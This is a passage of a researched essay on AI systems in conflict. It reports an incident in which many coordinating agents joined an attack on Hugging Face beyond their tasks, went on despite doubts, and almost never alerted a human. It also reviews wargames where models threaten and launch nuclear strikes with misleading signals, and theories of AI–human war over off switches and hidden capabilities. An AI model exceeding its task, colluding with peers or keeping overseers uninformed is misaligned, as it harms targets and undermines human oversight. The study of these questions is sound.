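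In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and spent six days at OpenAI. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

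Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents free-riding on each other's work, as members of a human war party might. Agents passed on discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Some were pressured to do so. One reluctant agent was told to "please honor commit" because the result might save hundreds of others.

These sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many of the volunteers had little time left or believed the scorer would fail them anyway. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment abandoned its own attempt shortly before it finished, because it judged the risk to its score too great. The agents were also very similar to one another. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, identifies a single internal OpenAI model as the main one involved and estimates that another,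 GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. Cooperation might be harder in a team of models with different training.

The group had no single commander, although a few agents assigned much of the work. The agents developed rules for claiming tasks, asking others to hold off and vetoing plans. One agent wanted to replace an absent teammate's file. It announced a countdown, acted when nobody objected, and received thanks when the teammate returned. Another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Others ignored requests to hold off, and one agent complained that somebody had changed its work despite such a request.

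Dissent did little to restrain the group. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and that there were "peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. They also describe an agent that asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

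The researchers may have missed some refusals, because they looked for some kinds of reasoning in only 10 to 30 records. The agents on the message board were also unrepresentative. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never joined it, and those that did had often already decided to cheat. But a search of all the records found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it, and others raised their concerns on the board instead.

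An outsider would have found it very hard to negotiate with this group. OpenAI had not ordered the attack, so its promises would have been only as reliable as its control over the agents. A promise from one of the coordinating agents would have been even less reliable, because the others could have ignored it as they had ignored requests to hold off.

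## What language models do in simulated crises

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no rival to bargain with. Researchers use crisis simulations to learn how AI systems treat an opponent. In these games, language models play rival leaders and choose among peaceful and violent moves.

### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy wrote down its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. A separate model then described the consequences. All five models escalated in sudden ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict.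 They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

Rivera and colleagues described some of the countries as revisionist, meaning that they wanted to change the world order, and every agent could read every country's description. An agent that armed against a revisionist neighbour may therefore have understood it correctly, so an arms race between agents was not necessarily the kind of spiral Jervis described, which occurs between frightened countries.

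*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the same game. The players advised the American president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. After their first decisions, an automated American weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they had to choose again.

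GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of GPT-4 for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, though with only 48 human teams the study could have missed smaller differences. Some of the differences it found were toward caution and others toward aggression. All three models more often ordered ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to use the automated weapon for targeting.

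The models simulated a team poorly. A single model wrote the lines of all six players, who kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony." A government that tested its plans this way would therefore hear little dissent. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

Payne's tournament, the source of the earlier example about GPT-5.2 and deadlines, simulated much longer crises. Each game had two fictional nuclear powers, each led by GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match,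 and both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, with complete surrender at the bottom and nuclear attacks on population centres at the top. Payne gave each option a number, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for full nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. Any move at a nuclear level had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going one to three steps further up the ladder than the model had chosen. Only the side that made the move knew that the extra escalation was an accident.

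In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher on the ladder. The 95 percent can include threats, because the ladder ranks a threat to destroy cities, at 850, above an actual limited strike. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's already extreme moves into it.

The scoring limits what these games can show about bargaining theory. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, always at the other's expense, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the destruction did not count against the winner. If both players want only to win, c_A and c_B are in effect zero, and no settlement is better for both than fighting. The tournament can therefore show how models make threats, read each other and respond to pressure, but not why rivals miss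 a deal that both would prefer.

### What a deadline changes

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory then won. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
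| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

If deadlines had no effect on GPT-5.2's chances of winning, its six wins and six losses would still split this unevenly between open-ended games and games with a deadline about 6 percent of the time. The change in its behaviour is harder to attribute to chance. Against other models, it reached 450 or higher in one of four open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2 percent of the time.

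A rational player that is behind on the last turn gains nothing by holding back, like the agent that scored 1 or 0 in the 100-dollar game. A known final turn also removes the threat of later punishment, as in Chupilkin's games. But loss framing, which seemed to make some models gamble in the risky-choice experiments, predicts the same behaviour. GPT-5.2 justified one nuclear strike by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat," which fits both explanations.

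A researcher could test whether players gamble to escape a loss by scoring them on how much territory they hold at the deadline instead of on whether they win. An unbiased player that was behind would then have no reason to accept a gamble that lowered its average result, but a player trying to escape a loss might still take it.

The deadline may not be the cause, because the scenarios in which Payne set deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, he told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat could mean execution for the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

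Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, kept the deadline fixed and varied who was winning. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The two countries were competing for a resource, and the model's side was behind 10 percent to 55, tied at 30, or ahead 55 percent to 10. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory. The table shows how often five of the models launched in 30 runs with an English prompt.

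| Model | Losing | Tied | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it could win without launching. It evidently can make an extreme choice on a last turn without the prospect of a loss, which weakens the case that loss framing explains its behaviour in the tournament. The prompt described the models' leaders as expecting to win and set no penalty for a launch.

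Claude Opus 4.6 launched to avoid defeat but not to turn a draw into a win. Loss aversion would explain this, but so would a steady reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a defeat 0, and the model subtracts 0.7 for launching. A win by launching is then worth 0.3, which is more than a defeat but less than a draw. The experiment also did not test whether models take risks to avoid losses, because a launch was certain to succeed.

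### Misreading an opponent

Payne measured the error in each forecast as its distance on the ladder from the opponent's actual move. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Errors about nuclear moves dominate these averages because the ladder's steps are larger near the top. Mistaking all-out conventional war for a diplomatic protest is a 97-point error, while mistaking an attack on a homeland base for a limited nuclear strike is a 125-point error.

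The direction of the errors is more informative. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' moves by an average of 43 points, Gemini overestimated them by 55, and Claude's errors nearly cancelled out. Private information alone should make a sound forecaster err about equally in both directions, so consistent errors in one direction suggest misperception. Gemini's overestimates fit the hawkish biases that Kahneman and Renshon described, and GPT-5.2's underestimates are the opposite. But each model faced only a few opponents, so a handful of unusual games could have produced either pattern.

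Some of the most damaging errors came just before a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won. GPT-5.2's past restraint was a reasonable guide to its resolve, which was private information. But Claude could have inferred from the known deadline that a losing opponent now had good reason to escalate.

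Accidental escalations occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so. Opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression, which Payne regards as the fundamental attribution error.

Rational players might have done the same. A player that had escalated on purpose could also have claimed an accident, so the claim alone would have given an opponent little reason to believe it. Since no more than about 15 percent of nuclear-level moves went wrong, an opponent who assumed that such a move was deliberate would usually have been right. Bias would be easier to detect if researchers asked the models how likely they thought an accident was and compared their answers with the true rate.

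### Threats without concessions

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level moves. For moves at 450 or above, Payne gives the rate as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another. Opponents de-escalated about as often after explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" (27 percent of 285 threats). Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves, so these figures don't show whether the threats had any effect.

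Fearon's account of signalling predicts that such threats would fail, because players lost little by making threats they didn't mean. Claude's signals in particular were misleading. At low levels of escalation its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but at levels between 200 and 500 it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Escalation was not a clear signal of resolve either, because it could win territory, which gave a player with little resolve almost as much reason to escalate as a determined one.

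No model chose any of the ladder's eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest action any model chose, returning its forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9 percent of all actions. Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

Three other features of the games would discourage concessions. The milder action usually lost territory under the scoring rules. A player that conceded could not hold its opponent to a ceasefire, which created a commitment problem. And some prompts included a warning that backing down would lead allies to defect or encourage other challengers. A rational player, a player worried about its reputation and a player obsessed with honor would all have refused to concede.

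Other evidence suggests that models can propose compromises when the format allows it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models, including GPT-5.2. The arms-control questions offered only a choice between cooperating and refusing. In a small follow-up, the researchers added "None of the above" and let the models describe what they would do instead. The models chose this option in 14 of 24 responses on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

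### Motives that the prompts supplied

In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found models arguing that they had to act before the balance shifted. This is the reasoning behind preventive war, but the prompt had told each side whether it was rising or declining. Claude wrote that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again." Payne describes no rule that made the rising side stronger over time. The games therefore show that the models can argue for preventive war, but not whether a real shift in power would lead them to start one. A better test would raise one side's strength on a known schedule, quickly in some games and slowly in others, since Fearon predicts war only when the shift is large and fast.

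The first-strike scenario came closer to an explicit commitment problem. Each player was told that its opponent was preparing a nuclear attack and that hesitation meant annihilation. In one such game, Gemini chose full nuclear war on turn 4. In another, Claude noted that the intelligence was uncertain and began by returning its forces to their starting positions.

Payne also gave the leaders personalities. The prompt described one as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, and Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool." Such a profile may lead the model to play a part, just as a prompt that tells a model it is angry may. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the profiles did not cause the differences between models, but the profiles could still have caused behavior the models shared,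 such as the refusal to concede.

The two simulated countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and the models' training text includes a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy from that period. Payne argues that if the models had been copying history, they would have behaved more alike and avoided nuclear war. But much of the Cold War writing on strategy discusses how to threaten and fight with nuclear weapons, so a model could draw on it and still act differently from Kennedy and Khrushchev.

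### Single questions and small changes

Models chose nuclear weapons far less often in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, which had no opponent, territory or victory. The models gave about 380,000 responses to its 151 scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time, depending on the model, and recommended using them less than 2 percent of the time.

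Even a low rate of nuclear strikes per decision can add up over a long crisis. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of a strike, about 45 percent of games between two players making 15 decisions each would include at least one. The tournament's models went well beyond this, probably partly because the scoring rewarded escalation.

The researchers put each prompt to a model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This is another example of an unstable reservation value, and here it could be very dangerous. The answers also varied by country. On average, the models recommended nuclear options 31 percent of the time for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences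 in doctrine, which the benchmark could not distinguish from bias.

Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly, by 4 to 8 percentage points, for three of the eight models. Loss framing predicts an increase, but so does rational calculation, since a state that faces destruction has less to lose by fighting. The mention of a nuclear strike may also have raised the rate by suggesting the idea.

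The prompt's language had a much larger effect on some models. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same prompt in Japanese, its launch rate fell from 93 to 17 percent when the two sides were tied, and from 40 percent to zero when it was winning. When it was losing, it still launched 90 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate when winning fell from 53 to 13 percent. GPT-5.2 and the other models that nearly always launched in English also nearly always launched in Japanese.

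A second experiment changed only the language in which Sonnet had to write its analysis. With the English prompt and a winning position, it launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Since the prompts were otherwise identical, a poor translation can't explain the gap. But Sonnet had launched only 40 percent of the time without any instruction about language, so the instruction to reason in English itself raised the launch rate.

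The odds and payoffs were the same in both languages, so neither private information nor a commitment problem can explain the difference. In Japanese, Sonnet acted as if a launch were worse, and it mentioned civilian deaths and moral duty more often. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims. A rival estimating such a system's resolve would have to know which language it reasons in.

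### Turning escalation down

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary users could restrain a model. They repeated the 2024 wargame scenario that starts without a conflict, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran each version ten times and scored the countries' actions, giving more violent ones higher scores.

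| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Ask for a plan that balances goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for de-escalation strategies before acting | 2.76 | 57% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is. No explanation of human war predicts that temperature would matter, because lowering it doesn't change the odds, the stakes or the opponents' intentions. Some of the escalation in this game must therefore have come from randomly selecting actions that the model had given a low probability. The experiment tested only one small model, and larger models may depend less on chance.

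Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But they did not measure whether the calmer countries met their goals. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost to every other model it faced. An owner who feared a similar loss might remove the request for de-escalation strategies when it was most needed.

### Stated reasons and real ones

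Much of the evidence for choosing between explanations comes from what the models wrote about their choices. Payne had them write their assessment and forecast before choosing an action, so they cannot have written this text to justify a choice already made. The text may still have had little influence on the choice. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its own deteriorating position and then carried on as before. Payne thinks that training on human ratings, which tend to favour harmless answers, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

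In Touchent's experiment, when Sonnet was winning and answered in English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs in which it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Moral reasoning may have prevented launches, but the required format put the action before the reasoning, so the model may have chosen first and then written a justification to match. Some models can also reason in hidden text before they answer, so the visible text may not include all of their reasoning.

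Newer models have replaced all three models in the tournament, and a model's behaviour in one test does not reliably predict how its successor will behave in another. Claude Sonnet 4 never chose full nuclear war in 14 appearances in Payne's games, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 destroyed a losing opponent in 12 of 30 runs of a different game, in which the opponent could not strike back.

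## Forecasts of AI conflict and what each assumes

Forecasts of AI conflict rest largely on theory because today's language models are a poor guide to future systems. Most start from the causes of war that Fearon described and argue that advanced AI will create the conditions for them. Some of these arguments assume that the parties are rational and unified, while others would hold even if they were neither.

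### Why capable AI systems might still fight

Clifton argues that AGIs clever enough to fight a war would not necessarily be able to avoid one. He lists six ways in which agents that maximise expected value can reach an outcome they all like less than some alternative, and argues informally that there are no others.

| Cause of conflict | Example | Can it happen when each side correctly predicts the other's strategy? |
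|---|---|---|
| Private information that a side cannot or will not disclose | A demands more than a strong B will accept | Yes |
| Inability to commit | A prisoner's dilemma without contracts | Yes |
| A stake that the sides can neither divide nor draw lots for | A holy site | Yes |
| Settling for a bad equilibrium | Both hunters chase rabbits although both prefer the stag | Yes |
| Miscoordination | Each driver expects the other to swerve | No |
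| Fear of opponents that punish cooperation | An agent always defects because it expects worse treatment if it offers to cooperate | No |

He expects private information, inability to commit and miscoordination to matter most.

His argument that the list is complete starts with agents that have no private information. Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that such agents can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself, as long as they can make conditional commitments and base their choices on a shared random draw. So if agents have no efficient equilibrium, they must be unable to make those commitments, lack a shared random draw, or have private information. Agents with an efficient equilibrium may still settle for a worse one, or may guess wrongly what the others will do.

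Clifton is inconsistent about indivisible stakes. He includes them in his list, but claims in a footnote that a war over such a stake is not inefficient for rational agents. This seems wrong by his own definition, which is based on a conflict's result. In the earlier example of the holy city, the winner of a war ends up with 0.9 and the loser with −0.1. Both would have been better off if the loser had handed over the city without a war.

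Wars between agents with different priors do not seem to fit anywhere on the list. In the earlier example, two sides with the same information each began 70 percent sure of winning. They had nothing to disclose, they could predict each other's moves perfectly, and no treaty was acceptable to both. Clifton could reply that each side expected to gain from such a war, but once it ended, both would have preferred the same result without the fighting.

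Better technology would not remove every cause of conflict either. Two agents that are very good at making binding commitments may commit to incompatible demands. Clifton suggests fallback commitments, in which agents whose first demands clash move to a second round of bargaining, and to further rounds if they clash again. He also describes surrogate goals. A developer could design an AI system to treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it treats a threat against what its owner values. If opponents then threatened the harmless act and carried it out, the owner would lose very little.

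Hammond and colleagues give an example of agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate. They trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

Clifton has a separate category for conflicts that are not costly to at least one of the AI systems, as with the spiteful and unforgiving agents described earlier. He cites a 2003 model by Abreu and Sethi in which a minority of unforgiving agents can persist in an evolving population if being more rational has a cost.

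His main conclusion would still hold if AGIs had inconsistent preferences, because he claims only that capability does not guarantee peace, and inconsistency adds another way for bargaining to fail. But the list would no longer be complete, because an agent whose preferences run in a cycle could reject every settlement in turn, even with full information and enforceable treaties. Divided actors are less of a problem for the list, since each part can count as an agent. The biased leaders in Jackson and Morelli's model would then be agents who expect to gain more from war than from any available deal.

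### Why war between AI and humanity might be likely

Goldstein goes further than Clifton, arguing that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between AI and humanity. He gives several reasons why the winner of a war between them would be hard to predict. An AI system's test scores do not translate into odds of victory, and there are no past wars of this kind to learn from. Weapons made for use against people may not work on software. AI systems are also hard to interpret, act unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations and make decisions much faster than people do.

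He recognises that two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds, so he adds three reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems and people may draw different conclusions from the same data. Both sides have reason to bluff, and each would have little evidence for checking the other's claims. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also put their chance of winning at 100 percent. In the 100-dollar game, such a player would demand at least 80 dollars, more than an opponent who judged the odds correctly would concede.

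Goldstein assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, but also relies on human overconfidence, which is a psychological premise. The premise that the two sides interpret the same data differently also falls outside Fearon's strict definition of rationality. Without these two premises, bluffing and private information can still cause a war, but it is less clear that they would do so more often between humans and AIs than between two states.

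Goldstein suggests designing AI systems to analyse information as people do, so that both sides reach similar estimates. This might not be enough, since even copies of the same model overestimated their chances of winning in Prasad and Nguyen's debates.

His argument about shifts in power depends less on psychology. He expects AI systems to grow stronger as developers use more data and computing power, and perhaps much faster once AI systems improve themselves. Sudden jumps in power would be the most dangerous, because rational rivals can often bargain their way through a gradual shift. His evidence for such jumps is that larger models have abruptly become much better at certain benchmarks. But he also argues that benchmark scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, so these improvements may not suddenly raise an AI's odds of victory. If power shifts without sudden jumps, his argument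 holds only if AI still gains strength too quickly for concessions to keep pace.

He thinks two disputes would be particularly hard to settle: whether AI systems may improve themselves, and whether people may keep an off switch. Any concession on either would change the balance of power, much as giving up the hill would in Fearon's account.

His third cause is a lack of focal points, which are options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. Schelling argued that coastlines and the distinction between nuclear and other weapons have helped enemies to limit wars without a formal agreement. Goldstein represents the problem with these payoffs:

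| | The other limits the war | The other fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| You limit the war | 0.4 | 0 |
| You fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the other side shows restraint with probability q, restraint is worth 0.4q and total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2q, so restraint is worthwhile if q is at least 50 percent. Focal points can make each side that confident of the other's restraint, but they usually work when both sides have something similar to protect. An AI system may have no cities or civilians for people to spare in return for its restraint, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

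This argument is better at explaining why a war might escalate than why one would start. Language models have also been trained on a great deal of writing about the limits that people recognise, but the frequent nuclear threats and strikes in Payne's simulated crises show that this training does not ensure that models respect those limits.

Goldstein says the structure of the AI side matters less than the game it is playing. He describes how AI systems might organise themselves, starting with strikes and ending with taxes and police forces, but thinks they could also fight a guerrilla war without a government. Structure matters more than he allows, though, because it affects whether a side can keep its promises. Nobody, for example, could have made a reliable promise on behalf of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A disorganised AI side would be harder to make peace with, but it would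 also struggle to sustain a large war, so scattered attacks might be more likely.

His conditions for peace follow from the causes he identifies. He argues that governments should measure AI capabilities better, limit how fast they grow, and find limits on war that both sides can recognise. Governments could also publish a "price list" matching each human city with a computing cluster, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. He also suggests trade, as well as democratic rights and a territory, such as Antarctica, for AI systems.

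Some of these proposals conflict. Varying the design of AI systems and tying them to existing countries is meant to make it hard for them to unite. Giving them a state of their own would make it easier, though it would also give people someone to negotiate with. The case for making that state a democracy rests on the record of human states. If democracies keep the peace because war harms their voters, this may not hold for AI voters with backup copies.

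### War between states over advanced AI

States might also go to war over AI that has no hostile aims of its own. The first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might become so powerful that no coalition could resist it. Nobody could then hold it to earlier promises to share the benefits or respect its rivals' independence. Rivals who foresee this may attack before the project succeeds. In the terms used earlier, such an attack is preventive because the attacker fears a later shift in power, although people often call it pre-emptive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the related prediction that states will deter one another's bids for dominance by threatening sabotage.

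The 100-dollar game can show how likely that shift has to be to cause war. Suppose A and B split the pot evenly, but A will later take everything with probability d unless B stops it. Waiting is worth 50(1 − d) dollars to B and war is worth 30, so B prefers war to the even split if d is above 40 percent. A could offer B a larger share now, but even the whole pot would be worth only 100(1 − d) dollars to B. No offer can therefore prevent war if d is above 70 percent.

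If both states had nuclear weapons and a war would cost each of them 45 dollars, that last threshold would rise to 95 percent. Sabotage is more tempting than war. If it cost B 5 dollars, reliably ended the project and did not provoke retaliation, B would prefer it to an even split whenever d was above 10 percent.

B acts on its estimate of d, which may be wrong. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what software it is running. Leaders who underrated AI would stay at peace when the model predicts war, while frightened leaders might attack a project that was never going to succeed. The forecast therefore does not assume accurate beliefs, but without them the technology alone is not enough to predict when a war would start. The forecast also does not assume that states are unitary. If a private company were building the system, its government's promises of restraint would be even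 less reliable.

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not go to war to keep it, so even a very large expected shift in power does not always lead to an attack. A state might also reassure its rivals by building an AI system that refuses to help it dominate them. The rivals would have to verify that the system would refuse and be sure that the state could not train the refusal away.

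### Agents that serve rival owners

Hammond and colleagues forecast a much wider range of conflicts, many of them less dramatic. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. Agents could also exhaust shared resources, extort money or escalate a military crisis. Hammond and colleagues mainly assume that owners with partly opposed interests will use agents to gain an advantage over one another.

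Their evidence includes a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, in which groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even with the best of 15 models, the resource survived in only 54 percent of cases. Later models may do better, but the incentive to take too much would remain.

Some mechanisms in this account belong to neither bargaining theory nor psychology. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Fast trading programs reacting to one another made the fall worse, although later research concluded that they did not start it. Programs can react to one another in this way without consistent preferences, beliefs about an enemy or any wish to do harm. Military systems that respond automatically to one another might do the same.

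Human supervision may not prevent conflicts between AI systems. Hammond and colleagues describe how an American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to overrule the system but trusted it. The people and the machine made the decision together, and bargaining theory would treat them as a single rational actor.

This account assumes the least about the actors, so it is the most likely to hold if AI systems turn out to be inconsistent or divided. It is also the hardest to refute, because Hammond and colleagues define conflict so broadly that almost any wasteful interaction between agents with different aims would count as confirmation.

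### A peace that leaves people worse off

Mohseni forecasts a bad peace instead of a war. He examines the hope that people and AI will go on benefiting from each other, a relationship he calls mutualism. The argument has four premises:

1. Mutualism lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI.
2. This requires either that people have enough leverage over AI or that AI cares enough about them. They have leverage if AI needs what they supply or if they can impose costs on it.
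3. People lose this leverage as AI becomes more capable.
4. AI goes on caring enough only while something reliably penalises the systems that do not.

The first is a definition and the third an assumption. Mohseni derives the other two from a mathematical model.

In this model, an AI system that does not care about people gives them resources only to keep itself productive. If it would keep a fraction θ of its full productivity without human help, it will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources. Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need a fifth of them to live as well as before. If θ is 0.7, the system would give up as much as 30 percent, so both sides can gain, assuming people can keep working on that share. If θ is 0.9, it would give up at most 10 percent, which is less than people need, so mutualism is impossible.

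Once AI no longer needs people at all, everything depends on how much it cares about them. Let α be the weight that the AI system puts on human welfare, with 1 − α on its own goal. Let κ be how much it can achieve with all the resources, x the share that people need and b their welfare before AI. Mutualism then requires:

α > κx/(κx + b)

In Mohseni's model, b is about 0.63. If x is 0.2, the weight α must be above 0.76 when κ is 10 and above 0.97 when κ is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 1 as κ grows.

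This last result assumes that the AI system's goals are insatiable. If resources became more productive at the same rate for humans and the AI system, κx and the required weight would stay the same. Mohseni accepts this, and also accepts that an AI system with no use for what people own could leave them alone.

People might halt AI development before they lose their leverage. In the model, they do so if they expect worse terms later. They may halt it even when there are terms on which both sides would gain from continuing, because the AI system could not credibly promise to keep those terms. The same commitment problem leads to preventive war. It also gives a highly capable system a reason to hide its abilities, whether or not it cares about people.

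Mohseni relaxes the assumption that each side is a unitary actor. Competing AI systems would offer people more for their help, but still no more than 1 − θ. Competing groups of people would undercut each other, so only those who controlled something AI could not get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, would keep their leverage. Most people could therefore be worse off even if people were better off on average.

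The fourth premise does not require AI systems to be rational, because systems that keep more resources spread faster whatever their reasons. Suppose AI systems that care about people leave them 20 percent of the resources. If monitors catch half of the systems that leave nothing and take 30 percent of what those systems have, the uncaring systems lose an average of 15 percent. That is less than the caring systems give up, so the uncaring systems spread faster. Correct beliefs matter more to the bargaining part of the argument. An AI system that underestimated how well it could do without people might go on giving them a generous share.

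### What a psychological account would forecast

Several of these works contain parts of a psychological forecast. Goldstein briefly suggests that people might attack AI systems out of fear as the balance of power shifts, or that leaders might blame AI for lost jobs and start a war as a distraction. He also mentions that people can enjoy the suffering of an out-group.

Clifton and Hammond and colleagues apply similar ideas to AI systems themselves, which might acquire spite or aggression from competitive training. Suppose a developer selects agents by how far they finish ahead of their rivals. An agent that gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 3 improves its lead by 2, so this selection rewards harming others. Agents selected only for their own score would learn to avoid the same trade.

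AI systems might also learn such traits from people. Negotiators often assume that any gain for one side is a loss for the other, so they reject deals that would help both. Clifton warns that an AI system learning what its owner wants could mistake this error for spite, and then harm the other side on the owner's behalf.

Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes which suggests that models' dispositions can affect how much they cooperate. Populations of agents played a repeated cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4 agents started at around 70 percent and declined, while Gemini agents were often below 60 percent. All the agents played the same game, so the incentives cannot explain the differences.

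These works present such traits as possible sources of conflict but do not forecast that the traits will cause wars. A fuller psychological forecast would predict that agents trained to beat rivals will fight more than agents trained to maximise their own score, and that rewording a crisis can change whether agents fight. It would also predict that some agents will keep fighting after they become able to inspect each other and sign enforceable treaties. Bargaining theory predicts that most fighting between rational agents would then stop, so researchers could compare the two accounts by adding these abilities to a simulated crisis with a costly war.

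| Forecast | Parties | Mechanism | Assumption about the actors | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability does not guarantee peace | AGIs | Private information, inability to commit, clashing demands | Each maximises expected value | Capable agents with opposed aims reliably find efficient deals without outside enforcement |
| AI and humanity are especially likely to fight | AI systems and people of similar power | Disagreement about the odds, fast shifts in power, no shared limits on war | Both are mostly rational, but people are overconfident | People and AI systems agree on the odds, and AI gains power slowly enough for concessions to keep pace |
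| States fight to stop a rival's superintelligence | States | Inability to commit after a shift in power | Leaders believe that the first to succeed will dominate | Leaders who hold this belief neither attack nor sabotage a rival close to success |
| Agents with rival owners waste what they could share | AI agents and their owners | Opposed incentives, threats, feedback loops | Agents respond to incentives or to each other | Agents with many different owners manage shared resources as well as a single owner would |
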